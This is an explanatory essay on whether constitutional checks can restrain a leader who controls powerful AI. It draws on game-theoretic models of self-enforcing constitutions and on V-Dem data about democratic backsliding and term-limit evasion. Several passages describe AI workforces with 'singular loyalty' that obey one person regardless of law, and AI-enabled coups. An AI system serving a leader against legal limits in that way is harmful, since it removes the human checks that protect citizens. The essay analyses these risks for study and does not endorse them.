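# Can Institutions Restrain a Leader Who Controls Powerful AI?

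## What it means to restrain a leader

A constitution gives a leader powers and limits them. It may let a president command the army, appoint officials and veto laws, and also forbid him to jail opponents without trial or stay in office after his term ends. But the leader commands many of the people who would have to enforce these limits. Political thinkers have long asked why such a leader would obey the limits. Artificial intelligence (AI) changes the question because governments already use it to watch people and sort the information they collect, and future systems may do work that rulers have always needed people to do.

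Much of the difficulty in restraining a leader comes from loyalty. A leader swears an oath to an office and a constitution, but he may put his career, his family or his party's hold on power first. The people below him face a similar choice. A general must obey the law, but he may feel that he owes his rank to the leader. Personal loyalty means loyalty to the leader as a person, regardless of what the office, the law or the constitution requires.

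### Madison's answer

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), part of a newspaper series arguing for ratification of the United States Constitution, James Madison assumed that officeholders would be ambitious. Rather than count on finding better leaders, he asked how to arrange the offices so that their ambition would do some good. He thought external safeguards had proved inadequate, so the structure of the government itself had to keep each branch in its place. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written the essay, but the internal evidence points to Madison.)

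Madison argued that each branch needs a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others. They should also depend as little as possible on the other branches for their pay, since a judge whose salary depends on the legislature's goodwill is independent in name only. Madison allowed an exception for appointing judges, because the job needs special qualifications and a judge with permanent tenure soon stops feeling dependent on whoever appointed him. Most importantly, the people who run each branch must have the legal means to resist encroachment and a personal motive to use them. Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition," so that a senator, for example, defends the Senate's powers because they are his own.

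Madison saw dependence on the people, through elections, as the primary control on government, and rivalry between offices as an extra precaution that experience had shown to be necessary. He also counted on the division of power between the states and the federal government, and on the variety of interests in a large country, which makes it hard for a majority to unite against everyone else.

Madison, however, was designing for a weak executive. He thought that the legislature naturally dominates in a republic, so he wanted to split it into two chambers, and he suggested that the executive might need fortifying. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), by contrast, describes a presidency that has grown with each new technology, from Lincoln's telegraph to radio, television and social media. Rozenshtein, a law professor and former national security lawyer at the US Justice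 Department, expects AI to enlarge the office far more than any of these did.

Madison's scheme also needs rivals with ambitions of their own. If a legislator can keep his seat only with the leader's approval, his ambition gives him a reason to serve the leader instead of counteracting him. The same goes for a judge who hopes the leader will promote him. Capture is the usual word for a leader's control of a nominally independent body that ought to check him. A captured court still hears cases and issues judgments, so capture can be hard to see from outside.

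### The kinds of check

An institutional restraint is any rule or body that makes a leader give up something he wants because breaking the rule would leave him worse off. That consequence matters more than the rule's wording. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) similarly defines accountability as actual constraint on a government, through demands that it justify its actions and through possible sanctions. The paper distinguishes these demands from sanctions. A journalist, for example, can expose misconduct but cannot impose a penalty for it.

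Courts, legislatures and watchdogs such as ombudsmen check other parts of the state, which Lührmann and colleagues call horizontal accountability. Citizens check the state through elections and political parties, which is vertical accountability. Citizens can also protest between elections. The media and civil society provide diagonal accountability, a separate category because they rely on others to act. Reporters, for example, inform voters and legislators, who may then act. These types of accountability do not always change at the same time. By Lührmann and colleagues' measures, horizontal accountability in South Africa began to improve in 1984, diagonal accountability began to improve only in 1990, when the government released political prisoners, and vertical accountability reached higher levels after the 1994 elections.

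This scheme has no separate place for refusal by the people who carry out orders, although the other checks depend heavily on it. A court can order a prisoner's release, but a jailer has to open the door. Refusal is often undramatic. Civil servants delay, read an instruction narrowly, or never learn what the president wanted. Rozenshtein recalls Harry Truman's prediction that Eisenhower, used to the army, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and find that nothing happened, and claims that the real constraint on presidents has always been practical, not constitutional. The practical limit is surely large, but his claim seems too strong, since he also lists cases in which the Supreme Court ruled against a president who claimed emergency or wartime powers.

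Officials can also limit a leader by refusing or delaying orders, but in doing so they may be blocking an illegal order or frustrating a lawful policy that people voted for. Supporters of a strong presidency see bureaucratic resistance as a defect for this reason. The case for refusal as a check is therefore strongest where the order breaks the law. Some scholars describe a constitution as self-enforcing when leaders obey it because enough people would act together against a breach, which also depends on people being able to recognise one.

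### Coups and slow erosion

Some breaches are easy to recognise. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) defines coups as illegal attempts by the military or other state elites to oust a sitting executive. Rulers who fear a coup often turn to coup-proofing, which means arranging the armed forces and security services so that they cannot unite against the leader. In an executive coup, or self-coup, an elected leader suspends the constitution and takes power in a single move, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992.

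In executive aggrandizement, an elected leader weakens the checks on him one by one, usually through legal means such as referendums, new laws and friendly majorities in parliament, so that he can present each change as the voters' wish. Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan is one of Bermeo's main examples. In a 2010 referendum, voters approved two dozen constitutional changes, which gave the president the power to name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014 a new law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges and control the board that disciplines them. Within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. Another law allowed the national intelligence agency to collect data from any entity in the country without a court's permission.

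Bermeo counted five self-coups during the 1990s and only one in a democracy, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Her data end soon after that, so the decline may not have lasted. Still, a self-coup is easier to refuse than a series of amendments, because it gives soldiers, judges and voters a moment at which to say no. It is much less clear which of the two dozen Turkish amendments a citizen should have treated as the breach, especially as some of Erdoğan's measures also reduced the power of military and civilian elites with poor democratic credentials of their own.

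### Watching people and changing their minds

Whichever route a leader takes, he would like to know who may resist him and to prevent that resistance. Monitoring tools collect and analyse information about people, and include phone taps, spyware, facial recognition and AI that reads messages. Influence tools change what people believe or do, and range from propaganda and AI persuasion to bribery and blackmail. The two kinds of tool can be used together. For example, a phone tap may reveal a secret that the leader can use for blackmail. Rozenshtein cites leaked documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose system monitors millions of social media posts a day and generates personalised counter-messages to them.

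In Madison's terms, monitoring makes resistance more dangerous for a rival, while influence changes the rival's ambitions. Both can also be useful to people other than a would-be autocrat. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that better surveillance could also expose a group plotting a coup.

### What AI adds

Rozenshtein divides the state's use of AI into three stages: collecting data, analysing it and acting on it. In a current example of collection, agents of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which enforces immigration law, use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by face or fingerprint. According to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), the app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, and agents have pulled images while detaining American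 protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

The same department uses ELITE, a tool from the technology company Palantir, for analysis. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, reports that the tool uses generative AI to help deportation officers extract information from records such as rap sheets and warrants. Errors matter more when analysis is done on this scale. If a monitoring system covers a whole population, even a small error rate can produce a great many false positives, which are innocent people flagged as threats.

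Network defence systems already routinely act without a human decision each time, at a volume no official could consider case by case. Rozenshtein says the federal cybersecurity agency's autonomous systems block more than a billion suspicious connection requests across the government every year.

The number of such uses is growing. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, a commentary sharply critical of the department, put the January 2026 inventory at more than 200 AI uses deployed or in development, almost 40 per cent more than in July 2025. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reported that law enforcement was the most common purpose. Such a count is crude because it gives a minor office aid the same weight as a face-recognition app.

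These examples fall short of fully automated coercion. Blocking a network connection coerces nobody, and in the immigration cases the software informs officers who still make the arrests. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which weakens when subordinate parts of a system have goals that conflict with the goals at the top. The paper is about control in general, but the idea applies fairly directly to a leader. If the officers who must act have consciences or careers of their own, a leader who sees everything and decides at once may still not get his way, and that may protect everyone else.

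### Three situations that are easy to confuse

Arguments about leaders and AI often conflate very different cases. In the most ordinary case, which exists in 2026, a leader buys AI services that others can also get. The technology may even be free. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration body, used Llama 2, an openly released model from Meta, to classify federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. A newspaper or an opposition party could run the same model. The government's advantage was that it had the emails and was the employer.

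A leader with privileged access can use AI that his rivals cannot get, such as a stronger model, an earlier release, or a version without the usual refusals. The lawyers who challenge him and the reporters who investigate him would then have worse tools than his staff. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties, within and across countries, to keep access to the most advanced AI, as one way to prevent an extreme concentration of power. Outsiders cannot easily judge how far any government has moved towards privileged access, since official secrecy would cover many of the most important uses.

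The most far-reaching case is a leader whose AI can replace most of his staff. Powerful AI, in this sense, can do much of the work of the analysts, officials, propagandists and soldiers on whom a government now depends. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that even dictators currently need supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and that those supporters can abandon them. AI that carried out the key functions of the state at a dictator's command would end that dependence. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could also make coups more likely. An AI workforce has singular loyalty if it obeys one person or a small group regardless of the law.

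The technology does not make singular loyalty inevitable. Developers could try to build law-following AI, which refuses illegal orders even from its legitimate user. Rozenshtein lists this among his possible remedies but cautions that nobody has yet worked out how to teach a model what following the law means.

As of 2026, no leader has an AI workforce that can replace the human one. Rozenshtein reports that Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing video, lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000. But that is only one kind of work, and it still needs 20 people.

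The distance may shrink quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a system can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found slower doubling, about every four months, using a stricter standard of 80 per cent success.

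Running a ministry takes more than the ability to complete long tasks at a computer, and policing a street takes even more. But AI might help a leader control officials before it can fully replace them. Rozenshtein argues that existing tools, or those of the next few years, could check every memo in the executive branch against a model trained on the president's speeches and orders, leaving officials in their jobs but with much less room to resist. This is a forecast, and he documents only that DOGE sorted replies to one mass email and used AI on the replies to another to assess whether employees' work was critical to their agency's mission.

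## Why leaders obey rules they could break

Political scientists and economists have tried to explain why a ruler who cares only about himself might obey a constitution that no outside body can enforce. Most of their answers come from game theory, the study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. The same country, with the same people, army and money, can have several equilibria, including one in which the ruler respects the law and another in which he plunders the country.

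### Two groups of citizens and a ruler

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In its game, a ruler can violate the rights of one of two groups, both or neither. Each group sees what he has done and decides whether to accept it or challenge him. A challenge harms the group that makes it, and only a joint challenge reverses the violation.

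Some invented payoffs show the difficulty. Suppose each group has 10 a year when the ruler respects its rights, and the ruler has 4. He can seize 4 from either group. A challenge costs 1 to each group that makes it. If both groups challenge, the victim gets its property back and the ruler loses office and gets nothing. These are the results if he robs group B:

| Who challenges the ruler | Group A has | Group B has | Ruler has |
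|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Only A | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Only B | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Both | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Group A does better by staying out, whatever B does. B knows this and would only lose another 1 by challenging alone, so it gives in too. If the ruler robs both groups at once, each group's best choice depends on what the other does. Each gets 9 if they challenge together and 6 if they both give in, but a group that challenges alone gets 5. So both groups will give in if each expects the other to.

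A better outcome is possible when the game repeats every year. Group A may then defend B because it expects that otherwise B will not defend A next time, and the ruler will rob them both from then on. A gives up 1 this year to avoid losing 4 in every later year. The result is the simplest form of self-enforcing constitution, in which the ruler foresees a joint challenge and leaves both groups alone.

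The bad equilibria remain, however. The ruler can keep robbing both groups if neither expects help from the other, or he can rob B indefinitely while A looks on. Weingast thinks differences between groups make it hard for citizens to settle on the good equilibrium by themselves. A written rule can help because both groups then know in advance which acts count as a violation, even when the ruler has harmed only one of them.

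### Elections as a signal

In *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006, final version 2011), Fearon builds on Weingast's game and asks why citizens who can threaten to revolt need elections, when they could revolt whenever the ruler governs badly.

Fearon's answer depends on what citizens can see. In his model, a ruler divides part of a fixed sum among many citizens each period and keeps the rest. Citizens can protest at some loss to themselves, and the ruler falls if enough of them do. When everyone can see how much each citizen gets, the threat of revolt restrains the ruler well, even without elections. If the sum is 100 a year and the ruler values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, the citizens can make him hand over as much as 90 a year. This is because keeping 10 a year indefinitely is worth as much to him as taking all 100 once and losing office.

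In a large country, though, people mostly see what happens to themselves. A citizen who loses his share can't tell whether the ruler has cheated others, or whether they would join a protest. A small protest may also go unnoticed. Fearon shows that if outsiders notice a protest only once it reaches a certain size, the citizens get nothing in any peaceful equilibrium.

Elections help restrain a ruler because everyone knows when one is due. If the ruler cancels it, each citizen sees this and knows that the others have seen it. If the election is held, the result combines millions of private judgments about the government. A ruler who loses and refuses to leave can therefore expect people to act together against him. Elections also prevent some revolts. Citizens often can't tell bad government from bad luck, so without elections they would sometimes have to overthrow a ruler who had done nothing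 wrong, just to keep the threat of revolt believable.

Fearon acknowledges a weak point in this argument. If a ruler pads the vote in a few places or quietly threatens a broadcaster, citizens receive different signals about whether the election was fair, and they must again guess what others will do. His example is Vladimir Putin's gradual undermining of Russian democracy. The model thus helps explain why executive aggrandizement is harder to resist than a cancelled election.

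The wave of transitions to democracy between 1989 and 1992 may be evidence that coordination matters this much. Fearon points out that the share of countries that were democracies rose from about a third to almost half in those years. Of the 31 transitions, 18 took place outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. He finds it very unlikely that so many countries happened to become rich enough or equal enough at the same time, and more likely that people copied what they had seen elsewhere. He does not claim that his models explain the wave, and the collapse of Soviet power changed much besides people's expectations. Marinov and Hyde (2014) address coordination more directly in *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*. They argue that reputable foreign observers help citizens coordinate against fraud and discredit losers who complain without cause, and they report that patterns of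 protest after elections fit this account.

*A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) presents a model in which elections can emerge as a way for ruling elites to share power, even when citizens pose no threat of rebellion. If this is right, surveillance that made mass revolt hopeless would not by itself end elections. But it would matter a great deal whether the ruler still needed the other elites.

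### Why a selfish leader would accept a court

*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) considers the captains who take risks to put a leader in power. He can reward them only after he wins, when he needs them less. To show why, Myerson imagines two peasants who arrive at the same ripe field. A fight would hurt them both, so each peasant follows the ruler's decision about who may harvest, as long as he expects the other peasant to follow it. The ruler can charge for such decisions without sending a soldier to the field, so he is tempted to stop paying his captains. Captains who foresee this will not fight for him.

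The leader can solve this problem by giving up some of his freedom. Myerson's absolute leader deals with each captain separately, so if he cheats one, the others never find out. A leader with a court, meaning a gathering of his chief supporters, lets them tell each other how he has treated them. If he cheats one of them, they all stop trusting him. Myerson calls the court weak if its members can only refuse to help the leader against the next challenger, and strong if they can bring him down at once.

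In his example, power brings in 90 a year and a challenger appears on average every five years. When each side has 30 captains, a captain needs 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile, so the leader's captains receive 75 of the 90. A leader with a strong court can credibly promise to pay this. An absolute leader cannot recruit anyone once his rivals have more than about 12 captains, and a leader with a weak court cannot once they have more than about 16. So even a purely selfish leader has a reason to give his supporters the power to remove him, since otherwise he would have too few to win.

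This protects the captains, but not necessarily anyone else. Myerson argues that a constitution can protect the wider public too, because if a leader who has always claimed to obey it breaks it, his supporters may wonder whether he will also break his promises to them. He thinks a democratic constitution is in danger when the holder of its most powerful office is confident that his active supporters would still trust him after he openly violated it. New democracies are fragile partly because a leader who built his following through bribery or private violence will not alarm his followers by continuing to use them.

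But protections for insiders can spread to other people. Myerson traces English common law to Henry II's need, around 1160, to assure former supporters of both sides in a civil war that they would receive equal treatment. Rulers later extended such rights to more of the population.

### Allies who can see and can rebel

Many dictators set up legislatures and parties that seem to limit their own power. In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (2009, final version 2013), Boix and Svolik argue that these institutions help a dictatorship survive by allowing the leader to share power with allies. A council that meets regularly lets allies see how the leader is dividing offices and money. This makes it harder for him to hide a real breach of the power-sharing agreement, and makes allies less likely to revolt over a false rumour. But they argue that power-sharing works only when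 the allies could credibly rebel.

In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, Svolik models how a leader can escape the threat of a coup. The dictator uses his position to take power from his allies, who threaten a coup to deter him. This threat still restrains him in what Svolik calls a contested dictatorship, but not in an established one, where he has gathered too much power. The dangerous period for his allies is therefore early, when each power grab may look too small to justify the risks of a coup.

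Boix and Svolik disagree with theories that rest mainly on shared expectations. They argue that the political opportunities of a leader's allies, rather than any agreed signal to act, determine whether a threat of rebellion is credible. If expectations matter more, a leader gains most from AI tools that confuse or isolate people. If opportunities matter more, the main question is who commands the troops, the budget and perhaps the AI systems. Meng supports the second view in *Accessing the State*, arguing that institutions constrain dictators only when they give other elites access to the state and so empower potential challengers. By that standard, giving elites seats on a powerless council would do little to constrain a leader.

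Political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, with their co-authors, focus on how many people a leader must keep happy. An online summary of their book *The Dictator's Handbook* distinguishes between everyone who could in theory choose the leader, those who actually choose him, and the winning coalition, the supporters he needs to stay in power. A leader with a small winning coalition can buy its loyalty with private favours, such as monopolies and well-paid posts. A large coalition is too expensive to buy one person at a time, so he has to provide things that benefit many people at once. The theory therefore predicts that a leader whose winning coalition shrinks will have less reason to govern for the public.

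### The chance that a plot succeeds

In Myerson's strong court, the captains can act together before the leader stops them. Monitoring tools could change this. The step below, which is not in his paper, extends his example to show how.

A leader who keeps his promises pays out 75 a year and keeps 15. Myerson assumes that the leader discounts future income at 5 per cent a year and has an even chance of surviving each challenge. Keeping 15 a year is then worth 100 to him today. If he cheats his captains and they fail to remove him, he keeps all 90 a year until the next challenger arrives and defeats him, which is worth 360 today. If they remove him, he gets nothing.

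When removal is certain, the leader gets 100 if he pays the captains and nothing if he cheats, so he pays. Suppose he buys software that reads the captains' messages, and arrests enough plotters to cut their chance of removing him to 90 per cent. Cheating is then worth a tenth of 360, or 36, so he still pays. If better software cuts their chance to 60 per cent, cheating is worth 144 and he stops paying. The constraint fails once their chance falls below about 72 per cent, even though the leader has the same captains and the same income as before.

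Real leaders and plotters don't know their odds this precisely, so we shouldn't expect their behaviour to change abruptly at 72 per cent. But the example shows how surveillance could improve for years with little visible effect on a leader's behaviour and then have a large one. If the captains had known from the start that he would have the better software, they would not have fought for him, so the tool helps a leader most when he acquires it after his supporters have put him in power.

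Surveillance is similarly decisive in Gomes (2026), a formal model of economic growth in which a government pursues political control by investing in digital surveillance. Deep autocracy can coexist with fast progress in AI if the surveillance works well. If it works badly, deeper autocracy goes with a decline in AI technology, output and welfare. These are numerical results from a theoretical model, so they show what could follow from its assumptions, not which path any real country is on. They do suggest that a ruler with poor surveillance might harm the economy by tightening political control, and that better tools would prevent that harm.

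### How many people a leader needs

Surveillance makes supporters less able to punish the leader. An AI workforce loyal only to him could also make him less dependent on them, as *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, warns. In Myerson's example, if machines fought as well as 30 captains and cost 30 a year to run, the leader would keep 60 a year, worth 400 to him today, without having to promise anyone anything. The captains could still refuse to fight for him, but he would no longer need them.

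Machines like these would also weaken Myerson's explanation of why reigns of terror are unusual. He accepts that tyrants such as Ivan the Terrible and Stalin could abuse their own courtiers by keeping them too suspicious of one another to conspire. But he thinks such regimes are weak in the long run because every regime eventually faces an outside challenge, and in a chaotic battle it needs captains who serve willingly and show initiative, which frightened men do badly. A machine army, if it worked, might not have this weakness.

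In a paper presented at the American Economic Association's January 2026 session *Models of Autocracy*, Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja study rulers who govern through agents who could overthrow them. In their model, less competent rulers are more likely to rule alone when the office brings in a lot of money with little effort. Their abstract does not mention AI, but automated tax collection or policing could plausibly put more rulers in that position.

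How much of the danger comes from armies is open to dispute. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) finds that the greatest threat to democracies comes from large-scale automation of labour and the possibility of rising inequality, while military automation and cheaper repression contribute. This fits the models fairly well. Workers can strike and taxpayers can withhold money, so a ruler who depends on them has to offer something in return. If machines produced most of the country's income, he could ignore many people besides his soldiers.

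But a leader who needs fewer soldiers and clerks may come to need chip suppliers, data-centre operators and the engineers who maintain his models, who could then join the winning coalition. Whether they would restrain him depends on whether they could act together to stop the systems and whether he could replace them. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, warns that the AI boom in China and America could instead create a class of "kowtowing elites".

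### Recognising a breach and acting on it

Weingast's and Fearon's models depend on citizens noticing a breach and believing that others will respond. A leader could use influence tools to undermine both conditions. He might persuade group A that group B deserved its treatment, or give different people different accounts of what he did. Even an unpopular leader could get away with a breach if he made each group doubt that the other would help.

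Monitoring tools could also make protest riskier. Suppose that 50 citizens share equally the 90 that Fearon's ruler gives up from his 100 a year. Each receives 1.8 a year, so each would accept an expected loss of up to 16.2 to preserve the arrangement. If cameras and arrests raise the expected loss from protesting to 20, the threat of protest is no longer credible, even if every citizen knows exactly what the ruler has done.

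AI could also help citizens. Cheap translation and drafting make it easier to organise, and software that compares election returns from thousands of polling stations might expose fraud that would otherwise remain a rumour. Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013), in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, model an election purely as a public signal of the incumbent's popularity. When the result is highly informative, citizens can coordinate well enough to make him comply even after a close vote. They also find that less informative elections can sometimes lead him to step down.

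To coordinate, people have to know that others have received the same information and believe it, so more information doesn't always help. If an AI assistant separately tells a million citizens that an election count was false, each may still wonder what the rest have heard. Fearon notes a related problem with election monitors, who often sent confused signals as their numbers grew. A single finding from a trusted body may help people coordinate more than a thousand private analyses, even if some of the analyses are more accurate.

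Software could also either hide a leader's orders from his allies inside the government or reveal them. If software carries out an order that once passed through several offices, fewer people learn of it, and the leader comes closer to Myerson's absolute ruler, whose captains cannot see what he does to the others. The same software could keep a complete record of his orders, and an ally with access to it would know more than courtiers did. But an ally would have that access only if the leader allowed it or could not prevent it.

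A leader may well refuse to share power. In a paper from the same 2026 conference session, Paine analyses what he calls the threat-enhancing effect of power-sharing. A share in power helps the opposition defend what the ruler has promised it, but it may also help the opposition attack him. A ruler who fears this may prefer risking a revolt to sharing power peacefully. Paine finds that strong defensive capabilities for the opposition partly offset this effect. By that logic, a leader has less to fear from giving allies secure records of his orders than from giving them control of armed drones. But records good enough to prove a breach could still help those allies organise his removal.

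## How often institutions have held so far

Game theory can explain why a leader might obey a rule he could break, but to learn how often leaders do, we need the record of real governments. No leader in that record had powerful AI, so it can only provide a baseline.

### How many democracies survive a decline

Much of the evidence comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg that asks country experts to rate hundreds of features of each political system. Its Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers features including fair elections, free expression and freedom of association. Because ratings fluctuate, V-Dem's researchers look for episodes of autocratization, meaning sustained moves towards autocracy. An episode starts when the index falls by at least 0.01 in one year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends when the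 score stops falling for several years or clearly recovers.

Using this method, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found 44 countries moving towards autocracy in 2025 and 18 moving towards democracy. In 2005, 12 were moving towards autocracy and 27 towards democracy. The number moving towards autocracy peaked at 50 in 2021, but the drop since then may not be an improvement, because an episode also ends once an autocrat has consolidated power, as in Russia and Turkey. Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and democracy has broken down in 15 of them. Eight of the 13 that are still democracies began to decline only this year or last, so it is too early to count them as successes.

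Some of the 44 cases provide little evidence about restraints on elected leaders. Soldiers seized power in Burkina Faso and Niger. In Peru, which has had seven presidents since its decline began, some scholars blame the legislature for the decline. Still, executive aggrandizement has been the typical pattern over the last 25 years.

*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) looked further back, at every democracy from 1900 to 2019. It found that democracies rarely began to decline in any given year, but that most declines that had ended by 2019 had led to breakdown. Counting each year of each democracy that was not already declining, no decline began in 4,278 of 4,374 country-years, or 98 per cent. Of the 84 declines that had ended, only 19, or 23 per cent, stopped before democracy broke down. Another 12 were still under way.

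The survival rate barely changed, from 22 per cent for declines that began before 1993 to 23 per cent for later ones. But declines became more frequent, and 59 of the 96 began in 1993 or after.

These figures probably understate how often institutions hold once a leader challenges them. A decline enters the data only after the index has fallen by 0.10, so an attempt that a court or a party stops early may not be counted. For example, V-Dem dates the end of South Korea's last episode to 2023, so the president's failed attempt to impose martial law in 2024 counts neither as a decline nor as a survival. If a leader never tries because he expects to fail, that year is counted among the 98 per cent without a decline.

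Boese and colleagues also found that democracies with strong judicial constraints on the executive were more likely to avoid a decline and more likely to survive one, as were those with a longer history of democracy. Wealthier democracies were more likely to avoid a decline, but not more likely to survive one. These are correlations, and courts may be strong partly because the country's leaders were already inclined to obey them.

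### Recovery after a breakdown

A breakdown need not be permanent. A U-turn, as V-Dem's researchers use the term, is a decline followed within about five years by a linked recovery. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) found 98 U-turns between 1900 and 2022. They made up 48 per cent of all episodes of autocratization and 70 per cent of those in the last 30 years. Nord has since reported 102 U-turns in 198 episodes.

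In 39 of the 44 U-turns that started in a democracy, the institutions failed and democracy broke down before the recovery came. Nord and Lindberg (2025) estimate that 46 per cent of declining democracies have come back after a breakdown since 1900, and 42 per cent since 1994. They stress the role of mass mobilisation, a united opposition and elections around which people can coordinate. The point about elections fits Fearon's account of them as a shared signal.

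Nord and Lindberg count only nine democracies that stopped a decline before breakdown, against 19 in the earlier study, so the count depends a good deal on how researchers code an episode. Both papers still find that roughly four in five declining democracies break down. Success can also be brief, as in the United States, which Nord and Lindberg listed among the democracies that had averted a breakdown and V-Dem listed among the decliners a year later.

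Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, think the talk of U-turns is dangerously optimistic. They point out that 36 of 68 U-turns between 1900 and 2022 started and ended in countries that were not democracies. They also checked whether countries that had returned to democracy kept their restored level for five years. Most did before 1994, but nearly 90 per cent have failed to since then. The two exceptions, Mali and Malawi, were no longer democracies in the sixth year.

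Part of Bianchi and colleagues' explanation is that the old leader leaves loyalists behind. In Sri Lanka, Mahinda Rajapaksa lost the presidency in 2015, but his loyalists still filled many of the institutions that his successor had promised to reform. In Poland, the Law and Justice party had packed the Constitutional Tribunal, which then obstructed the government that replaced the party in 2023. A new government may also come to like the powers it inherits. Zambia's Hakainde Hichilema, whom his predecessor had imprisoned, won the presidency in 2021 on a promise of lawful government, then restricted opposition parties and brought in intrusive cybercrime laws. V-Dem now classes Zambia as a borderline autocracy again.

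A restored democracy would presumably also inherit its predecessor's monitoring tools, and the new government would decide whether to dismantle them just after gaining the use of them.

### Presidents at the end of their terms

Term limits are a clearer test of institutions than a democracy index, because a constitution sets when a president must leave and anyone can check whether he did. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) follows 234 incumbents in 106 countries from 2000 onwards and records the strategies of those who tried to stay past their limits.

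Democracy Chronicles' *How Authoritarians Subvert Constitutional Constraints* quotes researchers' figures showing that about a third of presidents who reached the end of their term made a serious attempt to stay, and that two-thirds of those attempts succeeded. Out of 100 such presidents, about 67 would leave without a serious attempt to stay, 22 would stay on and 11 would try and fail. On these figures, term limits hold about 78 per cent of the time overall, but only about a third of the time when a president seriously challenges them. The second figure matters more if AI makes presidents more willing to try.

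Most of the methods leaders use to get around term limits look legal. Paul Kagame in Rwanda, Álvaro Uribe in Colombia and Abdelaziz Bouteflika in Algeria had their constitutions amended. Evo Morales in Bolivia relied on sympathetic judges to reinterpret the limit. Vladimir Putin found a successor he could control. In El Salvador, the congress controlled by Nayib Bukele's party replaced Supreme Court judges. Bukele won a second term in 2024 despite a ban on immediate re-election, and in 2025 the congress abolished presidential term limits.

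A president's attempt to stay past a term limit does not always destroy democracy, or even keep the president in office for long. V-Dem still classes Colombia as a democracy. Bolivia's Evo Morales got onto the ballot in 2019, but the election was annulled and the military forced him to resign.

Versteeg and colleagues found that courts approved these attempts more often than they blocked them, and suggest that broad resistance movements may work better. This finding and the link that Boese and colleagues found between judicial constraints and survival could both be right, though they seem to conflict. A president nearing his last term has often had years to choose judges, and courts he has already captured will approve his plan. Countries whose courts are still independent may see fewer attempts.

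### Is democracy really declining?

Some researchers question whether democracy is in global decline. V-Dem's ratings rest partly on expert judgment, and experts who keep reading about a crisis of democracy might rate countries more harshly than they used to. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng therefore used more objective indicators, such as how incumbents perform in elections and whether they accept defeat, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggest that the experts may be biased, or that leaders may have switched to subtler methods that objective indicators miss.

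*Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, a comment on the dispute over whether democracy is declining, argues that democracy stopped expanding and that disappointed observers mistook this for a general retreat. It accepts that democracy weakened in Hungary, India and Poland and collapsed in Thailand and Venezuela.

*Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at V-Dem, argues that whether democracy appears to be declining depends on how one defines and measures it. If democracy means that incumbents can lose, election results are good evidence. If it also includes a free press and a legislature able to investigate the president, these can weaken while election results stay the same. In V-Dem's 2025 scores for the United States, elections held steady while legislative constraints fell by a third.

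The size of the decline also depends on how countries are weighted. V-Dem's broader index of liberal democracy is back to its 1995 level, about 10 per cent below its peak, if every country counts equally. Weighted by population, it is back to its 1978 level and 30 per cent below its peak, largely because of a few very populous countries.

Little and Meng's result is evidence that elections can restrain a leader, since incumbents apparently still lose them. It is much weaker evidence about courts and legislatures. It also does little to explain away the low survival rate, because the rate was just as low before 1993, long before the present alarm could have influenced how experts saw current events.

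### The arithmetic of reliability

A check that usually works can still give poor protection over the long term. Suppose a country's institutions have a 95 per cent chance of restraining the leader in each term. Their chance of doing so for ten terms in a row is about 60 per cent (0.95^10). To have a 90 per cent chance over ten terms, they would need about a 99 per cent chance in each.

We can roughly compare this with the historical record. In Boese and colleagues' data, a decline began in about 2.2 per cent of the country-years at risk, and about 77 per cent of completed declines ended in breakdown. These figures imply that about 1.7 per cent of democracies a year start on a decline that will destroy them. At that rate, a democracy has about a 93 per cent chance of getting through a four-year term without starting such a decline, and about an even chance of getting through ten terms.

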